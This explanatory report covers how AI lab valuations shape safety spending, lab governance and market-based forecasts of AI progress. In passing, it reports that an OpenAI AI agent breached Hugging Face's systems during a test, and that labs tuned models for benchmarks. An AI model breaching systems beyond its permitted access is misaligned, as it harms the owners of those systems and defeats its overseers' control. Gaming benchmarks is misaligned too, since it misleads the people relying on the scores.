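A lab that raises more money can spend more on safety even as safety becomes a smaller share of its budget. Suppose a lab spends 10% of a $1 billion budget on safety, or $100 million. If the budget grows tenfold and the safety share falls to 5%, the lab spends $500 million on safety, five times as much. But its other spending grows more than tenfold, from $900 million to $9.5 billion.

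The kind of safety work determines whether the amount spent on it or its share of the lab's spending matters more. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon costs about the same however many customers the lab has, so a larger amount buys better tests. Monitoring customers for misuse costs more as their number grows. Research on keeping more capable models under control is the hardest case to judge, because nobody knows how fast the problem grows as models improve. If it grows as fast as spending on capabilities, a falling share is a bad sign even when the amount is rising.

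### What labs disclose about safety spending

No leading lab regularly publishes how much of its money, compute or staff goes to safety. The 5% safety share in Gan's race model is an assumption that can't be checked against any public figure. The White House Accord does not require companies to publish their safety share.

Even a published share would be hard to interpret, because much safety work also improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps safety and interpretability research (which tries to work out what happens inside a model) in-house because this work has commercial value as well as public benefit. A lab could probably report a very low or a very high safety share without lying, depending on how it counted such work.

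The available figures cover single teams or projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people there were still working on the safety of highly capable future AI, down from about 30. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The programme offers AI tools, training and technical help to essential services in the United States. It should make society less vulnerable to AI, but it isn't research on making OpenAI's own models safer. OpenAI announced it after one of its AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test in July.

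### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI has made the clearest promise of any lab about safety spending. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, to use over four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of compute it had been promised. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, although its total use never came close to 20%. They also said there was no clear method for calculating the 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Tech Brew relays a later *New Yorker* report that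 the team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled in 2023. The team was asking for chips while investors were becoming willing to put in much more money, so in this case a higher valuation did not bring the promised safety spending. Customers also wanted far more computing power after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI could earn money from any chip it did not give to the team. It might have refused the same requests if it had had less money.

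Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of its total, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI later put its computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. A lab that wants its safety work to keep up with its growth has to promise a share of future compute.

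### Independent ratings

Since labs don't publish their spending, outsiders can only rate the labs' actions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing a loss of control over very capable AI.

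In 2025, Google and Meta could both spend far more of their own money than Anthropic could, yet both got lower grades on the index. A company's priorities therefore seem to matter more than its resources, at least among rich companies. But the grades depend partly on openness, so a lab that spent heavily on safety and published little about it would do badly.

### When customers pay for safer models

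A lab could spend more on safety because safer models sell better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore pay to make accidents rarer, either by training the model further on its own data or through the fee it pays the lab.

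The lab first decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates a fee with each company, and each company decides how much to add. Finally, the companies compete for customers. A company's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety training data the lab collects and k is the amount the company adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the lab's general data suits each company less well than its own. The cost of accidents is initially b, and it falls faster with more data when β is higher. The remaining costs are a.

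Each company wants a total level of safety of

(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of its data and A measures how much its profit depends on its costs. If the lab provides less than this, the company makes up the difference.

Tsoy's main result is that competition between these companies makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when customers switch, so a cartel would spend less on safety. In an illustrative case with five companies, moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and β = 0.5, the formulas imply that each company wants 76% more safety data than the cartel would choose.

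In Gan's model, labs race out of the same desire to take business from rivals. But a lab that causes a catastrophe harms everyone, whereas Tsoy's travel agency bears the losses from its own mistakes.

Stronger competition can still reduce safety, because it also reduces profits. In this example, each company's desired level of safety falls by 42% if ten companies instead of two share a market of the same size. The lab may invest in safety itself when it has many customers, because one investment makes the model safer for all of them.

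The lab itself may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose it sells subscriptions and can capture half of the gains in negotiations, and ρ is 0.5. While its customers are also investing, it collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. Labs usually charge companies that build on their models by the token, the small unit of text that models process. A lab that charges this way invests even less than if it sold subscriptions.

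Tsoy's model leaves out share prices but includes the size of the market, which investors are betting on when they value a lab highly. A larger market raises the companies' spending on safety, though less than proportionally. Tsoy's formula implies that when β is 0.5, a market ten times as large leads each company to want 4.6 times as much safety data. This is close to the example in which a tenfold budget comes with a fivefold rise in safety spending. Each extra batch of data prevents fewer accidents than the last, so it makes sense for a business to let safety's share of the budget fall.

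Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only problems that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Customers have good reason to pay for models with fewer of these problems. They have much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might escape its developer's control, since no single customer's purchase would prevent that. If labs fund only the safety work that customers will pay for, higher revenue should make everyday products safer but reduce the largest risks much less.

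### Charitable money from lab shares

A high valuation can also fund safety research outside the labs, because foundations, founders and employees own shares and can donate the proceeds from selling them. The sums could be very large, but hardly any of the money is reserved for safety.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations in America, which left very little for anything else.

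The foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？*, by the finance column 产经前哨 (2026), reports that the foundation approved up to $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. The foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which it describes as practical technical solutions for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. It has not announced how much of the $25 billion will go to resilience, or how much of that will go to research on controlling advanced AI. Some of its spending is clearly for other purposes, such as the $50 million for 163 local organisations, including arts groups and newsrooms, announced in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

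Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, and its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The fund can therefore grow faster than the valuation. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion at the baseline, the fund would hold $50 billion. At $1.5 trillion, it could hold 7%, or $105 billion. But the company's safety research stays outside the fund, and Anthropic gave AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so it isn't an independent source of money for the company's critics.

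Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million shares, so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

| Source of money | Value | Known grants | Amount reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
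| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million in 2025, then several hundred million in 2026 | an unspecified part of $25 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion at the offer price | no total published | none specified |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | about $112 billion at the offer price | no total published | none specified |

Anthropic's employees also donate, and the company is matching their donations with $2 billion. Some of this money will probably go to safety groups, because many of the early staff came from the AI safety community.

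Safety research outside the labs is a small field, so even a little of this money could transform it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Stan writes that two AI stock market listings could lead to $40 billion a year in giving, enough for more than 1,100 such grants each year. Nobody has promised that much to safety research, and outside researchers would struggle to spend it quickly because they also need trained people and access to the labs' models.

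Such gifts also make safety research financially dependent on the companies it examines. If AI shares fell by half, donors would have less to give just as labs were looking to cut costs. Researchers who depend on these donors might hesitate to publish findings that could lower the share price. Donors could reduce both problems by selling their shares early and committing the cash for several years.

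### Investors and OpenAI's restructuring

Investors can also use their money to change who controls a lab, as they did at OpenAI. The company began as a non-profit and later set up a commercial arm that capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept control, so it could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

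The next large investors wanted OpenAI to adopt a more conventional legal structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. The $40 billion round of March 2025, the largest private funding round up to then, could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

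OpenAI first planned to end the non-profit's control. It dropped this part of the plan in May 2025, after former employees and others objected and it talked to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and companies there. In October 2025 it removed the profit caps and turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the board and received 26% of the shares. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, and a safety committee can stop a release.

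The investors got the uncapped profits they wanted, but government officials prevented the end of non-profit control. The deal probably increased the pressure on OpenAI to earn money, but it also gave the foundation shares that could pay for safety research. Whether the deal was good for safety on balance depends largely on how the foundation spends its money and whether the committee ever blocks a profitable release.

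This is good evidence that investors gain influence when a lab needs capital. OpenAI had to accept conditions because it needed cash, not because its valuation was high. A lab with a high valuation and plenty of money can more easily refuse them, as Anthropic could have done by 2026.

### How the labs changed their safety policies

Labs' published safety policies set out the tests and protections they require before releasing a dangerous model. Two leading labs loosened parts of their policies as their valuations rose. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it reduce its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause.

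But about a week after narrowing its security standard, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. These filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users.

OpenAI cited rivals, not investors, as the reason for its new clause, and Anthropic did the same when it ended its pause commitment. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety governance does. The two pressures are hard to separate from outside, since a lab that falls behind its rivals will also struggle to raise money. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic plays down in its prospectus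 how much it would be willing to pay for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do this. If its managers privately intended to pay more, investors would have grounds to complain later.

None of these policies includes a safety budget, so a lab could loosen its policy while spending more on safety, or keep a strict policy while spending less. Changes to the policies are better evidence of how long a lab would delay a release than of how much it spends on safety.

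### Public benefit status

Anthropic now has public shareholders, so its legal structure matters more. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and Anthropic says its directors must also consider the people the company affects.

Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who give up profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so far above advisers' valuation of the company that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the public interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board could delay a profitable model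 for safety reasons with much less fear of losing a lawsuit.

But being a public benefit corporation does not force the board to delay anything or spend any particular sum on safety. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors strike the balance if together they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's size, a single wealthy critic could easily qualify. Winning would be much harder, because courts generally accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made it. Customers and the general public can't sue on this ground. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit becomes costly.

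### The trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's second protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of these seats needs additional approval. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors.

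Fundraising increased the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. Investors could therefore lose control of the board sooner by putting money into Anthropic. At OpenAI, by contrast, investors used their money to loosen the original structure.

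The trust can stop shareholders from replacing the board's majority with directors who care only about profit, and through that majority it could have the chief executive dismissed. It can't block a release or set a safety budget itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They do get advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them time to object.

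The directors elected by the trust can also lose their majority when a seat is empty. In early October 2026, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three others, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in a dispute between the two groups, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, which had been vacant since May.

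Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, according to Mowshowitz. Employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few such questions. If the trustees wanted to stop a release that would greatly increase the share price, the people who could overrule them would be among those who stood to gain the most. Even without voting, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

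Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees would see preventing an AI catastrophe as their main job, and describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than for safety. Its members in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They are well qualified to spot a badly run company, but they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's researchers or outside advisers for a technical judgement about whether a model is safe.

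### The founders' 50.1%

The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which also lets them fill the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. They keep this power even if Anthropic issues more shares or they give away nearly all of their own. An activist investor who bought every share on the market still couldn't force Anthropic to cut its safety budget.

However, the founders need to agree. Lichtenberg reports that if most of them can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. A split among the founders could let ordinary shareholders decide. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' group for 90 days.

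Under this arrangement, shareholders can't outvote the founders, whether the founders want to spend heavily on safety or decide that Anthropic has to move faster to keep up with OpenAI. In the second case, shareholders who are worried about safety would have to rely on the trust to act through its directors. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stakes should make personal wealth matter less to them, but they still have an incentive to raise the share price because a larger fortune means more for the causes they care about.

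### Pressure from suppliers

The voting rules give Anthropic little protection from companies it depends on. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, and neither can vote on general matters. But Zinner points out that suppliers also have rights under their contracts, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw further financing. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

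Anthropic's payments for compute might discourage it from delaying a model even if its suppliers applied no pressure. If its board delayed the next model for a year, the founders would keep their votes and the trust would keep its directors, but the payments would still fall due. The $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its listing would make such a delay easier to afford, unless it commits the money to more compute first.

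## Can market prices be used to forecast AI?

Investors lose money when they misjudge AI, so together they might forecast it better than people with nothing at stake. Prices also react to news within days, while surveys of AI researchers appear about once a year. But investors who value a lab are forecasting its profits, which depend on much more than AI progress. And if a high valuation helps the lab grow, the forecast may come true even if investors had no special insight into the future.

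### What goes into an AI lab's share price

A lab's valuation could double because investors expect AI to improve faster and earn more for the whole industry. It could also double because they expect this lab to win a larger share of the same profits, or because they accept a lower return. A forecaster can't tell from the price alone how much of the increase comes from expectations of faster AI progress.

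Expected progress and expected profits can move in opposite directions. If a newcomer releases an equally good but much cheaper model, AI has advanced faster than investors expected, but the established labs will probably earn less from each customer.

People may also buy AI shares as insurance. Someone who fears losing their income to AI might want shares that would rise if that happened, even if they think it unlikely. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. In the model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it. The household then consumes 75% as much as before. Dividends from AI stocks more than triple at the same time, so they pay most when the household most needs the money. With Chen's numbers, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times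 as much to the household as in an ordinary year.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI stocks per dollar of dividends | Price of other stocks per dollar of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

At a yearly chance of 1%, AI stocks cost twice as much as other stocks for the same dividends. Almost all the gap comes from the insurance motive. If the household could protect itself fully by also buying the founders' shares and other private AI capital, Chen's formula would give prices of about $9.10 for AI stocks and $8.80 for other stocks.

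AI stocks could therefore be expensive because investors fear AI, rather than because they expect to benefit from it. Fear of extinction lowers prices instead, since nobody would be left to collect the dividends. If a singularity had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the $26.50 in the table would fall to $20.50.

Chen chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't show how much of today's prices comes from hedging. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The results on prices don't depend on that proposition.

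### How feedback weakens the signal

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of fast AI progress over the next few years, and then a lab's price jumps. The forecaster believes that such a jump is 80% likely if progress will be fast and 40% likely if it won't. The probability of fast progress rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%

Now suppose investors are so enthusiastic, partly because of earlier price rises, that a jump is 70% likely even without fast progress. Replacing 0.4 with 0.7 in the formula gives only 33%, so the same jump is now barely evidence of fast progress.

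The error grows if the forecaster treats several jumps as independent evidence. Anthropic's valuation jumped at three consecutive funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. Three independent jumps of the more informative kind would raise the forecaster's probability from 30% to 77%. Three of the less informative kind would raise it to 39%, or to a lower figure if each jump helped cause the next.

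In a boom, a price that fails to rise can be more informative than one that rises. For example, enthusiasm might make a price jump 95% likely if AI progress is fast and 70% likely if it isn't. A forecaster who started with a 30% probability of fast progress would then raise it to 37% after a jump, but lower it to 7% if there was no jump.

These calculations treat enthusiasm as noise. If the lab spends the money on compute, the jump could also make fast progress more likely, and the forecaster should raise the probability a little further. But that adjustment depends on how much the lab can achieve with the money, and it can be correct even if investors know nothing about AI.

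### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Its example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make the outcome less likely, as when police deter crime by going where a model predicts it.

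They call a forecast stable if it is still the best forecast after people have acted on it. One of their examples, a biased coin, shows how a stable forecast differs from one that would have been right if nobody had published it. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 60% raises the chance to 63%. If the forecaster then publishes 63%, the chance rises to 63.9%. Repeated updates settle at about 64.3%, where the forecast equals the chance of heads.

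The coin's original 10-point bias grows to 10/(1 − 0.3), or 14.3 points, by the same formula as for the loop gain. A forecaster who publishes 64.3% will therefore look perfectly accurate, although the forecast itself added 4.3 points.

A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should go further and publish 75%. The chance of heads would then be only 67.5%, so the forecast would be too high, but the coin would also be more predictable, which would reduce the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

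In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions could defeat any public economic forecast, but in 1954 Herbert Simon and others proved that some forecasts can influence an outcome and still match it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts this history and shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently. It also shows that these forecasts can be useless, because a forecast can match the outcomes it produces without explaining any of the differences between them.

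In a hypothetical case, investors give each of ten similar labs a 50% chance of success and fund them all equally. Five succeed, and nobody could have known which. The forecast was accurate on average, but it didn't help anyone pick a winner. If investors had instead put all their money into five of the labs, forecasts of 100% for those and 0% for the rest might also have come true. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise warns that when predictions fulfil themselves, stability can be a "vacuous guarantee" of performance.

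How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A company deciding whether to buy AI software next year needs to know how good the software will be, and a stable forecast is fine for that. A government considering a limit on data centres needs to know what would happen with less investment. Valuations are a poor guide to that, because they reflect the expectation that investment will continue.

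A self-fulfilling forecast can also be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of Moore's law, which predicted steady improvement in computer chips. The industry adopted it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

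### Benchmark scores as signals to investors

Investors can't see most of what a lab knows about its models, so they partly rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this creates another loop. Money flows to labs with high scores, which gives labs more reason to train for the test.

Dave and colleagues built a simulation with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and four kinds of funders. The developers gradually learn which abilities raise their score on each benchmark and invest in those, even when customers need something else. Keeping the test questions secret brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further away on a few. The simulation was built to suggest hypotheses, and it is not evidence of how real investors behave.

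But labs sometimes tune models for a test. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard where users vote on answers. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released. Investors who relied on the ranking would have overrated the public model, and forecasters who relied on the resulting market prices would have repeated the mistake.

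### Why interest rates might reveal expectations about AI

Government bonds avoid some of these problems. No lab receives money when the price of a bond rises, and the market is far too large for AI investors to dominate. Any feedback would probably make the forecast less likely to come true. If expectations of fast AI progress raised interest rates, companies would pay more to borrow for data centres and might build fewer.

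Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have less reason too. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. The simplest version of the theory is

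real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points, while an extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises it by one. Greater uncertainty about the future lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

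In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

Markets could be wrong about this for a long time because investors gain little by correcting them. An investor who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree while money still matters. After an extinction, or in a world where everyone is rich, the winnings would be worth little. The investor could save less instead, but tens of millions of people would have to do the same to move the interest rate.

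Evidence from ordinary growth gives the theory some support. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a June 2026 version of the paper finds that countries with higher expected growth also have higher medium-term real interest rates. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship. None of these studies covers growth as fast as some people expect from AI. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, still discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

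### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested whether bond investors respond to AI news. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when investors bid up the price. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

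If the theory about interest rates is right and the releases were good news about AI, yields should have risen. Instead, the yields of some US government bonds fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, to separate good news from bad. Its median date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. To check whether chance could explain the changes in yields, they picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around those. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for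 testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Number of dates | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| General AI moved closer on Metaculus | 17 | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| General AI moved further away | 13 | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The evidence that yields fall around good news is fairly strong in the shorter window. It is weaker in another test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yields in time, where the probabilities for good news are 3% and 12%. The fall remains when any single release is excluded, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

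Yields usually started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside testers often get early access, so the news may have leaked. But something unrelated to AI could also have caused the early fall.

The same method found no clear response in the S&P 500 index or in Nvidia's shares. Nvidia sells chips to several of the labs, so its price should be among the most sensitive to AI news. Investors may have expected better models without expecting more profit for Nvidia, or Nvidia's price may have varied so much for other reasons that any response was hidden.

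### Rival explanations for falling yields

Under the standard theory, the falling yields mean that investors came to expect less growth, or to see extinction and extreme abundance as less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points, which they acknowledge is surprisingly large. It is hard to believe that faster-than-expected AI progress made investors that much more pessimistic about growth.

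Under other explanations, investors may still expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract for Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, AI makes owners of risky assets richer, while buyers of safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more. The reason is similar in Caballero's model, where AI enriches owners who save much of what they gain.

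In the post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron propose that AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, American tax revenue rises with it, but most government spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points. In the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which covered 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days. On Kung and Paron's estimate, extra productivity growth of only about 0.013 percentage points a year would explain that fall.

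So the same fall in yields could mean slightly faster growth or noticeably slower growth. If government debt had become safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. However, they measured only five-year insurance, and the government's finances might improve mainly after those five years.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise after disappointing AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist by 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases and 1.3 around the good ones.

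### The opposite result for open-weight models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the study to 47 models, of which 24 were closed and 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by roughly 10 around the open ones. Across all releases combined, the change was close to zero.

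Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors were probably not responding to technical progress alone. They may have thought that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or that companies would borrow more to run such models themselves. Release dates may also have coincided with other news. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the difference between open and closed models was more robust.

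Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, but this difference is central to Andrews and Farboodi's study. The two studies use different sets of models, and both sets are small. Until data from more releases settle the disagreement, forecasters can't safely treat falling yields as a sign that AI is speeding up or slowing down.

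### Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek's release

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* reports that Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company on Wall Street. The shares fell because investors worried that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, was offering a free AI assistant that it said used less data and cost a fraction as much as its competitors.

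A good model at a much lower cost was good news about AI progress, but Nvidia's shares fell. A forecaster who used them to measure that progress would have got the direction wrong. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which includes Nvidia, fell by only 3.1% that day, which suggests that investors were mostly revising their view of who would profit from AI.

They may have been wrong about that as well. Sarma and colleagues cite a report from the following month that the largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and in July it became the first company to be worth $4 trillion. Demand for chips seems to have risen as AI got cheaper. Investors couldn't have known that in January, so the price they set may still have been a reasonable bet.

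The episode is a poor test of feedback, because the fall didn't last. Nvidia didn't need to sell shares, and its largest customers could keep buying chips out of their own profits. The same fall at a lab halfway through a funding round might have had a much larger effect.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares have been even less steady. After a strong first day on 19 November 2026, they fell below the $83 offer price within a week, according to Thomas Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) in Fortune. Another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), reported that they were about 45% above that price by 4 December. The company's valuation therefore rose from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in less than two weeks.

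The prospects for AI can hardly have changed that much in so short a time, but small changes in investors' opinions can move the price a lot. In Peterson's formula, under the demanding assumptions, a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires revenue to grow by about 40% a year for ten years, and $2.2 trillion requires about 45%. The valuation would rise by the same amount if investors kept their growth forecast and lowered the discount rate from 15% to about 12.5%. Nobody can tell from the price which of these happened.

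The small number of shares on sale probably made the swings larger, because a few eager or nervous buyers could move the whole company's valuation.

Daily price changes contain a lot of noise but little feedback, because a day gives money raised at high prices little time to change what the lab can build. Over several years the noise should matter less, but the feedback has time to take effect, so a forecaster can't avoid both problems by choosing a different period.

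### Which prices deserve more weight

Price changes just after news are generally more useful than the level of a valuation, because the level may include years of feedback. Comparing several prices also helps. If chipmakers' shares fall while shares of companies that buy AI services rise, investors probably expect cheaper AI. If both fall, investors may expect less useful AI, or they may just be selling stocks in general.

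| Measure | Effect of the price on AI development | Most useful for estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in a private funding round | strong, because the lab receives the money | how much a lab can raise and spend |
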